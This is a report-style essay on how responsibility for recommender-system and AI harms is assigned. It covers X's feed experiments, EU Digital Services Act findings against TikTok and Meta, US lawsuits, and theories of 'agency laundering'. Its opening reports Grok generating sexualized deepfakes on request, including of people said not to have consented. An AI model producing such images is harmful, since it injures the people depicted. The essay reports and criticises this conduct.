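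X first responded publicly by warning users. Its safety account wrote that "anyone using or prompting Grok to make illegal content will suffer the same consequences" as people who upload it, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). The warning was fair to the people who typed the requests, because they knew what they were asking for. Grok produced what they requested, so the results did not come from some mysterious goal of its own.

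Users could not have made these images with Grok if xAI had blocked the requests, and could not have spread them so easily if the company had kept the tool off a social network. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. By the end of that year, the service had 83.5 million monthly users, according to an outside estimate. X had also filed three annual risk reports under European law without assessing Grok. In one, X described child abuse material as a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread a "low risk item". Vergnolle concludes that the safeguards "were removed, or never built". Outsiders can't yet tell which. The difference matters because removing a safeguard requires someone to decide that the protection is not worth having.

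In later tests, Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualized images of people even when users said outright that the subjects had not consented, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*. This makes it harder to blame the images on an oversight.

### What X's ranking does without a special boost

To learn how X's ordinary feed affects users, researchers need to compare people who see it with similar people who don't. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that did this without X's cooperation. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned American users to the algorithmic "For you" feed or the chronological "Following" feed, paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, and surveyed them before and after. The main sample had 4,965 people, 76% of whom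 already used the algorithmic feed.

The experiment switched the algorithm on for some of the other 24%, who had been using the chronological feed. Compared with those who stayed on that feed, they became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favorably. On an index combining all the questions about policy and current events, they moved 0.12 standard deviations to the right, roughly enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to the 55th. Neither their party loyalties nor their hostility to the other party changed detectably.

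Switching the algorithm off had no measurable effect on participants' politics. This matches an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which found no political effect when researchers replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one during the 2020 election. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that ranking may still affect political opinions, with some of its influence persisting in the chronological feed. Their participants followed more conservative activists after switching the algorithm on, and people keep following such accounts after it goes off. The researchers acknowledge that some of the asymmetry between switching the algorithm on and off could also arise because people who choose a chronological feed differ from others in ways the survey missed.

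They also used a browser extension to save the first 100 posts that hundreds of participants would see in each feed:

| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From news outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

The biggest change in the algorithmic feed is that it shows less news, while its tilt toward conservative posts is modest. Its posts also had nearly five times as many likes on average. The evidence for changes in opinion comes from about 1,200 people who started with the chronological feed, and the changes seem to have occurred mainly among Republicans and Independents. Most participants reported their own compliance. X has since rewritten much of its system, so these results describe the feed as it was in 2023.

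Newer audits have had similar results. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) compared X's "For You" and chronological feeds and found that political posts were 14.2% more common in "For You" (margin 9.1% to 19.8%). That would raise their share from 38% in the chronological feed to about 43%. Toxic, polarizing and right-leaning posts were also more common. The increase in right-leaning posts was similar for every type of simulated user, which suggests that X's system was not simply giving conservatives what they wanted. However, automated accounts lack a real person's history, so audits like this one are better at describing what X shows than at measuring its effects on people.

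Twitter's feed had a conservative tilt before Musk owned the company. The company's own researchers, working with academics, randomly assigned about two million users to a chronological feed and found that ranking favored right-leaning politicians and news sources over left-leaning ones, according to *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025). It did not favor extreme groups. Nobody has published an order to favor the right, so prediction and weights may have produced the tilt from users' behavior without anyone choosing it. The 2023 experiment can't separate the model's effect from that of rules such as the bonus for authors who paid for a badge, because it compared whole feeds. After Twitter's staff published the earlier result, its managers could no longer say that they hadn't known about the tilt.

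X's system may treat angry replies as a sign of interest, the same error Facebook made when it gave points for angry reactions. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study in which Stanford researchers surveyed 715 X users about their personal values and compared the answers with the posts in both of their feeds. Posts that clashed with a user's values were more likely to be amplified than posts that matched them. Some of the gap could arise because people choose the accounts in their "Following" feed, so any feed that adds strangers will probably clash with their values more often.

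*The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025), an audit of Twitter during the 2022 midterm elections, found that the ranked feed changed how much partisan and low-quality material people saw, but calls these effects small compared with the differences between users who followed different networks. Gauthier and colleagues found that ranking also affects whom people follow, which complicates that comparison. They also cite an independent experiment in which moving posts that expressed partisan animosity up or down in X's feed changed how people felt about the opposing party, and X could make the same adjustment for all its users.

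### Official inquiries into X

Regulators have so far not punished X for its ranking or for Grok. The European Commission fined X €120 million in late 2025, partly because its paid blue checkmarks could mislead users, and accepted X's proposed remedies in July 2026, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). X is still asking a European court to annul the fine, and the US Justice Department backed its case in September, according to Boston 25 News' *EU vows to defend its stand against X*. A separate European investigation into Grok began in January 2026 and was still open in early December.

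Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, also opened an inquiry in January. In October it said it had gathered extensive evidence on how X assessed risks, handled reports and made moderation decisions, and would now determine whether the company had broken the law. If Ofcom has reasonable grounds to think so, it will issue a provisional view and let X respond. By October xAI, now called SpaceXAI, had stopped British users from generating pornography with the separate Grok app. Libnanews reported that Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, X and the companies behind Grok on 23 November, accusing them of presenting the tool as safe. No court has ruled on the claims. SpaceX's AI business condemned sexual images of children and nonconsensual explicit images.

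The French inquiry deals most directly with ranking. Prosecutors are investigating Grok's sexualized images and whether X abused its algorithms, including by boosting far-right content. Police searched X's Paris offices in February 2026, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026). Musk did not appear for questioning on 20 April. In May the prosecutors handed the case to investigating judges and asked them to place Musk, former chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). Johanna Brousse, who heads the Paris prosecutors' cybercrime section, repeated the demand about Musk in a book published in September, as Noude's *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse* (2026) had announced.

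## Algorithm or design: what courts and regulators blame

French prosecutors can ask judges to investigate Musk and his companies, but nobody can put a ranking model on trial. Other laws that apply to recommender systems also place duties on the companies that run them. Still, officials often talk as if the algorithm were the offender. The wording matters because complaints about an algorithm, a product's design and a company's public statements each require different proof.

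### "Toxic algorithms" in Britain

In May 2024 Ofcom announced draft rules on children's safety under the headline "Tech firms must tame toxic algorithms to protect children online". "Tame" suggests a wild animal, but the firms had built these systems and could change them. The rules were more precise about who had to do what. The Online Safety Act 2023 requires service providers to assess and reduce risks to children. Ofcom's draft would have required providers with higher-risk recommender systems to configure them to keep the most harmful material out of children's feeds.

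The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published a report in July 2025 on "social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms". The committee had examined the false stories that spread online after a 17-year-old murdered three girls in Southport in July 2024, and the riots that followed. It proposed as a principle that users should be liable for what they post and platforms accountable for amplifying harmful content. Despite the report's title, it did not treat software as the responsible party.

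### What European law asks of companies

Article 27 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain in their terms which main factors determine their recommendations and how users can change those factors. Services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess serious risks that come from their design or operation, including their algorithms, and from how people use them (Article 34). They must take reasonable measures against those risks, such as changing the recommender system (Article 35), and offer at least one feed that does not rely on profiling the user (Article 38).

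Under Article 34 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), a company gains little by arguing that its model did something unexpected or that adversarial users exploited it, because it had a duty to look for both. In *Addictive platform design under DSA scrutiny*, the law firm Schjødt sees the Commission's recent cases as a shift toward tackling risks from design choices.

In the first of these cases, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not adequately assessed how infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalized recommendations could harm users (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). It also found that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it. In its view, users could easily dismiss TikTok's screen-time tools, and parental controls required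 time and skill from parents. The Commission wanted TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks and adapt its recommender system.

These findings are mainly about neglect, so the Commission can support them with TikTok's own risk reports, internal data and answers to official questions. It also reviewed the scientific research and interviewed addiction experts, but it did not have to show that the app had made any particular teenager ill. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that a TikTok spokesperson called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless". The maximum fine is 6% of global turnover. ByteDance, TikTok's owner, reportedly hoped for turnover of up to $186 billion in 2025, which would make the maximum fine about $11 billion.

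In July 2026 the Commission reached a similar preliminary finding about Instagram and Facebook, and again said the company had failed to assess the risks adequately, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026). It wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and make its recommendations "less engagement-oriented". Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) argues that the legal basis is contestable and that the finding is easier to understand as strategy and symbolism. The demand about engagement is also vague, since Meta could meet it by lowering a few ranking weights or by the very different step of replacing its target metric.

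In November the European Commission addressed the videos that TikTok recommends. The more someone interacts with one type of content, the more similar content the feed offers, which the Commission considers harmful when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* calls this a "rabbit hole". The Commission uses the term to mean repetition, which is much easier to establish than the escalation that critics of YouTube meant by it. A system that predicts engagement from past engagement will often recommend more of the same, so the argument can focus on whether TikTok assessed the danger and took effective measures against it.

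In February, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the Act "makes platforms responsible for the effects they can have on their users". In November she spoke of the algorithm instead, saying that every time someone scrolls or likes a video, "the algorithm serves more of the same", according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok's recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*. That headline attributes the breach itself to the algorithm, though only a company can breach the Act. TikTok rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). All three findings are preliminary, and the companies can contest them before the Commission decides whether to impose fines.

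### Anderson v. TikTok and Section 230

In the United States, people who sue a platform first have to get past Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. A person defamed in a post can therefore sue its author but generally not the site. Rasin, a law student, recounts in an article on the Anderson case that Congress added the section at the last minute to a 1996 law about online pornography, in response to a state court's decision that the operator of a message board could be liable for its users' defamatory posts.

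For many years, courts applied this protection to recommendations too. In 2019, for example, a federal appeals court in New York held that Facebook did not become responsible for other people's posts just by using algorithms to arrange and display them.

A lawsuit over the death of ten-year-old Nylah Anderson challenged this approach. TikTok's For You page recommended a video of the "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out, and Nylah died trying it. Her mother, Tawainna Anderson, sued TikTok and ByteDance for negligence and for selling a defective product. She alleged that TikTok knew about the challenge and still recommended such videos to children. A trial judge dismissed the case in 2022 because of Section 230, but a federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, revived it in August 2024.

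In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), Judge Patty Shwartz relied on the wording of Section 230, which protects a service only for information "provided by another". Eight weeks earlier, in *Moody v. NetChoice*, the US Supreme Court had considered state laws that restricted how platforms moderate and arrange posts. It said that a platform that compiles other people's posts according to its own editorial judgments creates its own expressive product, which the First Amendment protects as speech. Shwartz concluded that if choosing the videos is TikTok's speech under the First Amendment, it is also TikTok's speech under Section 230. Anderson was suing over the recommendation, so the immunity did not apply.

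The ruling is narrower than headlines about the end of Section 230 suggest. The court decided only that Section 230 did not bar the claims about TikTok's recommendations. Because the trial judge had dismissed the case so early, the court had to assume that the facts in the complaint were true. Shwartz noted that TikTok might resemble a mere repository of other people's videos if Nylah had found the challenge by searching for it. She also acknowledged that her conclusion might conflict with decisions by other appeals courts.

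TikTok lost partly because of how it described its own system. The Supreme Court had declined to say whether the First Amendment protects algorithms that "respond solely to how users act online". TikTok conceded that the system described in the complaint was not one of these and was indistinguishable from those the Court had called expressive. Shwartz therefore treated the recommendations as the company's choices. A platform that wants to keep the government from interfering with its feed has reason to call the feed its own expression, but under this ruling it loses immunity by doing so. The Federalist Society's *Let the Algorithm Speak* describes First Amendment protection and immunity as inversely related.

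Judge Paul Matey agreed that the case should continue but would have decided it differently. In his view, Section 230 protects TikTok for hosting a video that somebody else made, but not for distributing and recommending videos that it knew could be harmful. The complaint alleges that TikTok knew several children had already died after seeing the challenge on their For You pages. Shwartz needed only to establish whose speech the recommendation was. Matey's approach depends on what the company knew, which is closer to the usual idea of blame but requires more evidence, because Anderson would have to prove what people at TikTok knew and when.

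Law professor Eric Goldman (2024) objects in *Bonkers Opinion Repeals Section 230 In the Third Circuit* that "justice is not served when the wrong entities are held liable", and points out that the Blackout Challenge is older than TikTok and the internet. That is a good reason not to say that TikTok invented the danger, but it doesn't settle whether Nylah would have come across the challenge without the recommendation. Tom McBrien (2024), a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, thinks the court was right to let the claims about TikTok's design proceed, but he doubts its free speech argument in *In Anderson v. TikTok, the Third Circuit Applies Questionable First Amendment Reasoning*.

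### K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube

Lawyers for young people who say they became addicted to social media argue that the apps are badly designed products, which lets them sue without calling recommendations speech. In the first of these cases to reach a jury, a 20-year-old woman named Kaley, called K.G.M. in court papers, said that she had become addicted as a child and that this had worsened her mental health. She sued Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap, the maker of Snapchat. TikTok and Snap settled before the five-week trial in Los Angeles.

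According to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026), Kaley's lawyers concentrated on features such as autoplay, which they said lead people to use the apps longer and less intentionally. Meta's and YouTube's lawyers repeatedly questioned whether the evidence involved matters that Section 230 protects. YouTube also argued that it is a video sharing and streaming service, not a social media platform.

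On the facts, the companies argued that teenagers' mental health has many causes. That is true, and it is a serious problem for anyone who blames social media for a whole generation's distress. Kaley claimed only that the companies had harmed her. On 25 March 2026 the jury found that their negligence was a substantial factor in that harm, which doesn't require it to be the only cause. The verdict was based on evidence about her life, and it doesn't establish how much social media contributes to depression among teenagers in general.

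The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and the rest to YouTube. If that split applies to the whole $6 million, Meta's share is $4.2 million. In California, a plaintiff can win punitive damages only by proving malice, oppression or fraud, so the jurors must have believed that the companies did something worse than misjudge a design.

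Internal documents matter most for that part of a case, because they can show what staff knew. Some were public long before the trial. In a 2019 presentation that Haugen leaked, Instagram's researchers wrote, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." The figure covers only girls who already felt bad about their bodies, one in three of whom said Instagram made the feeling worse. Because people can be wrong about why they feel bad, the figure is better evidence of what researchers had told the company than of what Instagram caused. A plaintiff needs evidence of both what the company knew and what it caused, and documents usually supply more of the first.

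In early June, Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to order a new trial or overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Meta filed a notice of appeal in July, and YouTube did the same within a week. An appeals court may reconsider whether Section 230 should have kept some of the claims from the jury.

### New Mexico and the later trials

The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a case about child exploitation on its platforms. The state had sued under its consumer protection law and accused Meta of misleading the public about safety. Such a claim depends on comparing what a company told its customers with what it knew or did. Unlike Kaley's lawyers, New Mexico did not have to trace one child's illness to one feature.

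In October, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay a separate $25 billion penalty after a jury found that it had misled Facebook users about data privacy and its handling of hate speech, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026). Meta said it would appeal. The penalty is more than 4,000 times the Los Angeles jury's award, but the case concerned Meta's statements, so it is not evidence that Facebook's ranking harmed anyone's mental health.

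Most of the other cases ended before a jury could decide them. In August, several days into a trial in California, Meta settled with 52 state and territorial attorneys general. The settlement is worth up to about $18 billion and requires Meta to change how Instagram and Facebook work for teenagers. About $5 billion of that depends on whether the states reach similar deals with Snap, TikTok and YouTube. Florida rejected the settlement as too small.

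A second trial over individual claims in Los Angeles reached jury selection in late October. The plaintiffs, S.J., a 16-year-old from Illinois, and K.D.B., an 18-year-old from Mississippi, blamed autoplay and infinite scroll for their compulsive use. All four companies settled with both plaintiffs. Snap was the last, on 2 November, two days before opening statements. Novak Jones (2026), in *Snap settles with two teens during trial*, reports that the first school district chosen for trial had also settled with all the companies, and that the next test trials should begin in March 2027.

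Meta paid the two teenagers $7 million in total, according to anonymous Bloomberg sources cited in Chris Morris's *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million*. If the figure is right, Meta paid more to avoid the second trial than the jury in the first had ordered it and YouTube to pay together. About 9,800 personal injury cases remain, including some 2,000 from school districts.

Settlements also limit what the public learns. The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026) notes that they keep executives off the witness stand and internal documents out of public view. The lawyers had expected to question Mark Zuckerberg, Instagram's chief Adam Mosseri and Snap's chief executive, Evan Spiegel. These executives could have explained who chose the features and what they knew about the effects. In the states' case, Meta settled one day after Mosseri testified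 and before Zuckerberg had to. Companies settle for many reasons, and sources close to Meta told AFP that it settled K.D.B.'s case for commercial ones.

### Whether design is separate from content

Mike Masnick argues in Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) that the design theory is a way around Section 230 and that its distinction between design and content is unsound. He asks readers to imagine an Instagram with the same infinite scroll, autoplay and recommendations, on which every post is a video of paint drying. Nobody, he argues, would become addicted or sue. Since the features do harm only through the posts they deliver, he thinks a claim about design is really a claim about content. He also quotes Goldman, who calls the line between the two "illusory".

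The example shows that content is necessary for the harm, but not that design contributes nothing. To test design's contribution, a platform could show two groups of teenagers the same videos in the same order, with the next video starting automatically for only one group. If that group watches later into the night, autoplay made the difference. Platforms can run this comparison as an ordinary A/B test, so some of the best evidence about such features is probably in the companies' own records.

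Masnick's objection is stronger against recommendations. Changing the system that selects videos also changes which videos people see, and selecting other people's posts is much of what a publisher does. A forum that lists its newest posts first has also made a decision about presentation, and Masnick fears that small sites will face lawsuits over choices like that. So the lawyers in Los Angeles had good reason to emphasize autoplay, since a court could accept the design theory for autoplay and infinite scroll but reject it for ranking.

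Other lawyers and researchers want to extend the theory to ranking. A primer for judges by Costello, Kavanaugh and colleagues (2026) defines content as what users and advertisers upload, and design as how the platform organizes, ranks and recommends it. They compare a feed to a grocery store whose shelves rearrange themselves for each shopper. One sees mostly potato chips and another mostly tortilla chips, based only on what each is likely to pick up. On this view, ranking by predicted engagement carries no message and has a weaker claim to protection as speech. An endowment from the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, paid for the work, and the association's members would benefit if judges agreed.

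The primer and Anderson reach nearly the same result for opposite reasons. Shwartz held TikTok answerable because its feed expressed the company's choices, while Costello and colleagues want platforms to answer for feeds that express no viewpoint. A plaintiff who makes both arguments about one feed will have to explain how it can be both the company's speech and a product without a viewpoint.

Costello and colleagues also write that automated feedback loops, rather than "discrete editorial decisions", determine most of what users see. This accurately describes how the software picks the next video, but it understates the staff's part, since people at Facebook decided how many points each reaction was worth. Costello and colleagues do treat such decisions as design, for which the company is responsible, so their legal argument still holds. But a reader who remembers only the image of self-arranging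 shelves could think that no one had made a decision.

### What each claim has to prove

Nobody can prove in court that an algorithm is toxic, because no law makes that an offense. Each of the other descriptions identifies something a company did or failed to do:

| Claim | What the accuser has to show | What can remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The company neglected a risk (Digital Services Act) | It did not assess the risk properly or take reasonable measures | Whether the service harmed a particular person |
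| The recommendation was the company's speech (Anderson) | The platform itself promoted the video | Whether the company was negligent, which is for later in the case |
| The product's design was negligent (K.G.M.) | The negligence was a substantial factor in one person's harm | How the ranking model chose each post |
| The company misled the public (New Mexico) | Its statements did not match the facts | Whether any one feature caused harm |

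The last column shows why lawyers have made progress while scientists still disagree about social media and mental health. None of these claims requires anyone to find out how a trained model behaves with real users. This is convenient for plaintiffs, and it is also fair, because a company can be careless whether or not it understands its own model. But it makes the verdicts poor evidence about machine proxy pursuit, since a jury can find a design negligent without deciding whether the system found a way to meet its target that nobody specified.

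European regulators are better placed to find out, because Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets the Commission require the largest platforms to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of their recommender systems.

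## Why people blame the algorithm

Outside a lawsuit, people don't have to name who is responsible for a harm, and they were blaming computers for human decisions long before social media existed. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four obstacles to holding people accountable for harm done with computers. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, restates her argument and discusses how machine learning has changed it.

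### Many hands and a scapegoat

Nissenbaum took her idea of blame from another philosopher, Joel Feinberg. People are to blame for a harm if their faulty action caused it, and they are accountable if they step forward to answer for it. She feared that with computers nobody would step forward, sometimes because the people involved were honestly puzzled about who had caused the harm, and sometimes because they were avoiding the question.

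Two of her obstacles are habits of the software industry. Developers describe bugs as inevitable, so no one seems to be at fault for them, and companies sell software under terms that disclaim liability. A third, the problem of "many hands", arises because so many people contribute to a computer system that the part that visibly fails can be far removed from the decision that caused the failure. One team may write a component, another may connect it to outside software, and a manager who has read none of the code may decide when to release it.

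The remaining obstacle is the use of the computer as a scapegoat. People are tempted to blame the computer because it often did cause the harm, in the sense that it acted last. It may also have replaced someone, such as a loan officer, whom people would have blamed for the same mistake. Nissenbaum observed that once people have found one explanation, they tend to underestimate the part other people played. She compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, since the bullet plays an active part but has no intentions.

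Machine learning makes some of these excuses more believable. Cooper and colleagues imagine a model for detecting skin cancer that its developers expect to be right 94% of the time. The developers can describe any single missed cancer as one of the expected errors. If the model does worse than promised, they can call that a bug instead of admitting that they tested it badly. Statistical models really do make some errors that nobody can prevent, so "bug" is less obviously a way of dodging blame than it may have been in 1996. Responsibility is also spread across more people, since many companies now build on models that other companies trained.

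But it is often possible to trace responsibility even when many people were involved. Cooper and colleagues call this "an addressable technical challenge", and the history of Facebook's angry reaction supports them. Many people worked on that formula, yet the leaked documents show what staff proposed and who had to agree. Secrecy was the main obstacle, since outsiders couldn't work this out before the leak.

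### Agency laundering

Scapegoating can be an honest mistake, but *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (2019), by the philosophers Rubel, Castro and Pham, describes something closer to a trick. Someone who launders agency mixes their own decision with an apparently neutral process so that the process seems to have made it, much as a money launderer mixes illegal cash with the takings of a legal business so that all of it looks legitimate.

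Their main example has no computer in it. The head of a university department wants to abolish a subject but doesn't want to face the colleagues who teach it. She could do it on her own authority. Instead she hands the decision to a committee of people who she knows want the same thing, and when the teachers complain, she says that the committee decided. The definition that Rubel and colleagues draw from this has five conditions, all of which must hold:

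1. The agent is morally responsible for some area of activity.
2. The agent makes sure that something else, such as a committee or a piece of software, is part of the cause of what happens there.
3. The agent states or implies that this other thing is neutral, reliable or otherwise fit for the job.
4. This obscures how far the agent caused the result.
5. The agent therefore fails to give a proper account of events for which they are responsible.

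The fifth condition separates laundering from ordinary delegation. If the department head had appointed a committee because she believed in making decisions democratically, she would owe her colleagues an explanation only for appointing it, even if she could guess how it would vote. In the original story, her real reasons had to do with the result, and the committee kept anyone from asking for them.

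Rubel and colleagues consider Facebook's advertising system a clear case. In 2017, reporters from the investigative news organization ProPublica found that it let advertisers target a category called "Jew hater", with more than 2,200 members. The system flagged this audience as too small and suggested adding people interested in the "Second Amendment". Facebook approved the reporters' advertisement with minor changes. It later explained that software had built the categories from what users typed into their profiles. Its chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, said the company "never intended or anticipated this functionality being used this way".

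Rubel and colleagues don't doubt her, but they argue that Facebook still owed the public its reasons for selling advertisements with so little supervision, which saved it from paying people to check the categories. That is a fair demand, but the case seems less clear to me than the department head's, because the department head knew the result in advance and Facebook may not have. The third condition is also easy to meet, since any company that uses software for a task implies that the software is suitable. Facebook was right that software had created the category without anyone asking for it, but it should also have explained why it supervised the sales so little.

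Rubel and colleagues make the distinction clearer by comparing two practices at Uber, the ride-hailing company. Uber's app reminds drivers who are about to stop that they are close to their earnings goal for the day. Rubel and colleagues don't count this as laundering, even if it is manipulative, because Uber has openly said that it does this to keep people driving. The app also predicts when high demand will raise fares, and drivers who respond sometimes find that fares are normal. With these predictions, Uber presents its own pricing system as a fact about the outside world. "We are not setting the price," its co-founder Travis Kalanick said. "The market is setting the price."

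### England's exam grades in 2020

The best-known British example of an official blaming an algorithm concerns exam grades, and involved no platform and little or no machine learning. In March 2020 the government closed England's schools because of the coronavirus and canceled the summer exams, including the A levels that decide most university places. Gavin Williamson, the education secretary, directed the exam regulator, Ofqual, to base grades on schools' own judgments, standardized across schools (Williamson, 2020, *Direction under S 129(6) of the Apprenticeships, Skills, Children and Learning Act*). As far as possible, Ofqual was to ensure that "the distribution of grades follows a similar profile to that in previous years". Appeals would check whether the process had used the right data and applied the rules correctly. In its reply, Ofqual (2020) noted the direction and opened a consultation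 on how to carry it out.

Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) describes the resulting method. Teachers gave each student a grade and ranked the students in each subject. A statistical model then predicted the spread of grades for each school from its past results in the subject, adjusted for how well the 2020 students had done in earlier exams. Suppose the model predicts two As, eight Bs and ten Cs for a class of 20. If the teachers have given five As, the student they ranked third gets a B, however good that student's work was. For classes too small for a reliable prediction, the model relied more on the teachers' grades.

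Ofqual had good reason to standardize. Some schools had graded more generously than others, and students at the stricter ones would have suffered. The teachers' grades would also have raised the share of A levels at B or above from 51.1% in 2019 to 65%. To return to the 2019 share, about one grade in seven had to drop from B or better to C or worse, whether a formula, a panel of examiners or Williamson himself picked the students. The instruction about the distribution made it certain that many students would lose out, and the model determined which ones.

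When the results came out in August, almost 40% of teachers' assessments in England were lowered by a grade or more, according to Research Live's *Statistics body calls for exam results review*. Ofqual said that 96.4% of final grades matched the teacher's grade or were within one grade of it. That figure includes grades lowered by one, and missing by a single grade can mean losing a university place. After widespread protest, exam boards gave students the higher of the teacher's grade and the model's, and Ofqual's chair apologized publicly, according to Ofqual's *Annual Report and Accounts 2020 to 2021* (2021).

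Later that month the prime minister, Boris Johnson, told students at a Leicestershire school that their grades had been "almost derailed by a mutant algorithm", as PublicTechnology's *Johnson blames ‘mutant algorithm’ for exams debacle* (2020) reported. The London Economic noted that he had earlier called it "robust" and "dependable", and quoted a teachers' union leader who called it "brazen" of him to shrug off a disaster his own government had created. Schools Week's *Boris Johnson claims exams fiasco has been ‘sorted out’* added that the algorithm followed government instructions.

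Calling an algorithm a mutant implies that it has departed from its design. *Automated Trouble* (Saurwein and Spencer‐Smith, 2021), a study of harms on social media, similarly defines an algorithmic error as a result that conflicts with the rules, policy or intentions of the algorithm's owner. By that definition the exam model made no error, because it kept grades close to the pattern of earlier years, as Williamson had asked. Politicians changed their minds when they saw how this affected individual students.

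Johnson's remark fits most of the conditions for agency laundering, including the praise for the system's reliability before it failed. But ministers had not hidden their part in advance, since the government had published Williamson's letter. Ofqual also picked this model from several it had tested and decided how many years of past results to use.

The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021) divided responsibility more carefully. It found that the regulators in all four parts of the United Kingdom had acted with integrity, but that all four of their models had lost the public's confidence. It faulted them for checking few individual results before release, and thought the outcry over students whose grades were far below their teachers' predictions was foreseeable. It recommended clear roles for the person who commissions a model,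 typically a minister, and for those who build it. In January 2021 Williamson announced that the government would now "put our trust in teachers rather than algorithms". The model had in fact depended on teachers' rankings, and the target he had given it put it at odds with the teachers.

### Experiments on machines and blame

Several experiments suggest that people judge a decision differently when they think a machine made it. After Christie's sold a computer-generated portrait for about $432,000 in 2018, *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) examined who people thought deserved the credit. People who saw the software as more humanlike gave it more responsibility. Describing the software as an agent instead of a tool could also produce such differences, and it changed how much credit the artists and technologists got. The study is about credit for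 a picture, so applying it to blame for harm is an extrapolation.

In eight studies reported in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues asked participants to consider cases in which a company's hiring process discriminated by gender. Participants were less outraged when an algorithm had discriminated than when a person had, mainly because they did not think an algorithm could be prejudiced, and they were less inclined to hold the company responsible or legally liable. They also gave a company less credit for reducing inequality when its algorithm had done it than when its employees had.

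Intentions matter to blame, so it is reasonable to be angrier at a manager who despises women than at a program that copied a pattern in old hiring records. But it is a mistake to excuse the company because the program had no malice. The company chose the records and could have checked the results.

In *Hiding Behind Machines* (2022), Feier, Gogoll and Uhl report a laboratory experiment in which people could punish others for harmful decisions. Decision-makers avoided punishment more easily when they had delegated to a machine rather than to another person. This difference gives decision-makers a reason to use machines.

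Delegation may also change what people are willing to do. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, paid participants according to the die rolls they reported, so participants could earn more by lying. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they could instead give a machine a general goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit, without having to tell it to lie, fewer than one in five stayed honest. A company that tells its software to maximize watch time is in a similar position, although it usually has no specific lie in mind.

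These experiments make it plausible that a headline blaming "the algorithm" helps a platform, but they don't show how much, because none of them is about a recommender system or a news report.

### Who gains from a powerful algorithm

Companies benefit most obviously from blaming the algorithm. If a platform's harm is blamed on software that nobody fully understands, the public may ask for a better model instead of asking who set its target. Some companies can even use a software-generated apology in place of their own, as happened when reporters mistook text generated by Grok for a statement by xAI. Officials benefit in the same way. Johnson needed an explanation that did not involve his education secretary, and the "mutant algorithm" he blamed could not dispute his account.

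Critics can gain too, though this is harder to see because they think of themselves as the company's opponents. Lee Vinsel, who studies the history of technology, coined the word "criti-hype" for this in his 2021 essay *You're Doing It Wrong*. A company claims that its technology will transform the world, and the critic accepts the claim but warns that the transformation will be bad. This gives the critic a more dramatic story than software that works only fairly well would, and it also advertises the product. An advertiser who hears that Facebook can control people's minds may well want to buy ads there. Munger similarly complains that YouTube's opponents repeat its claims about its own technology.

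The word is useful as a warning, but it doesn't prove a critic wrong. Some powerful technologies are dangerous, and a critic who says so is not exaggerating just because the manufacturer also calls the technology powerful. Whether the critic is exaggerating depends on the evidence. In YouTube's case, the claim of mass radicalization went well beyond what anyone had measured.

### Whether the blame belongs to society

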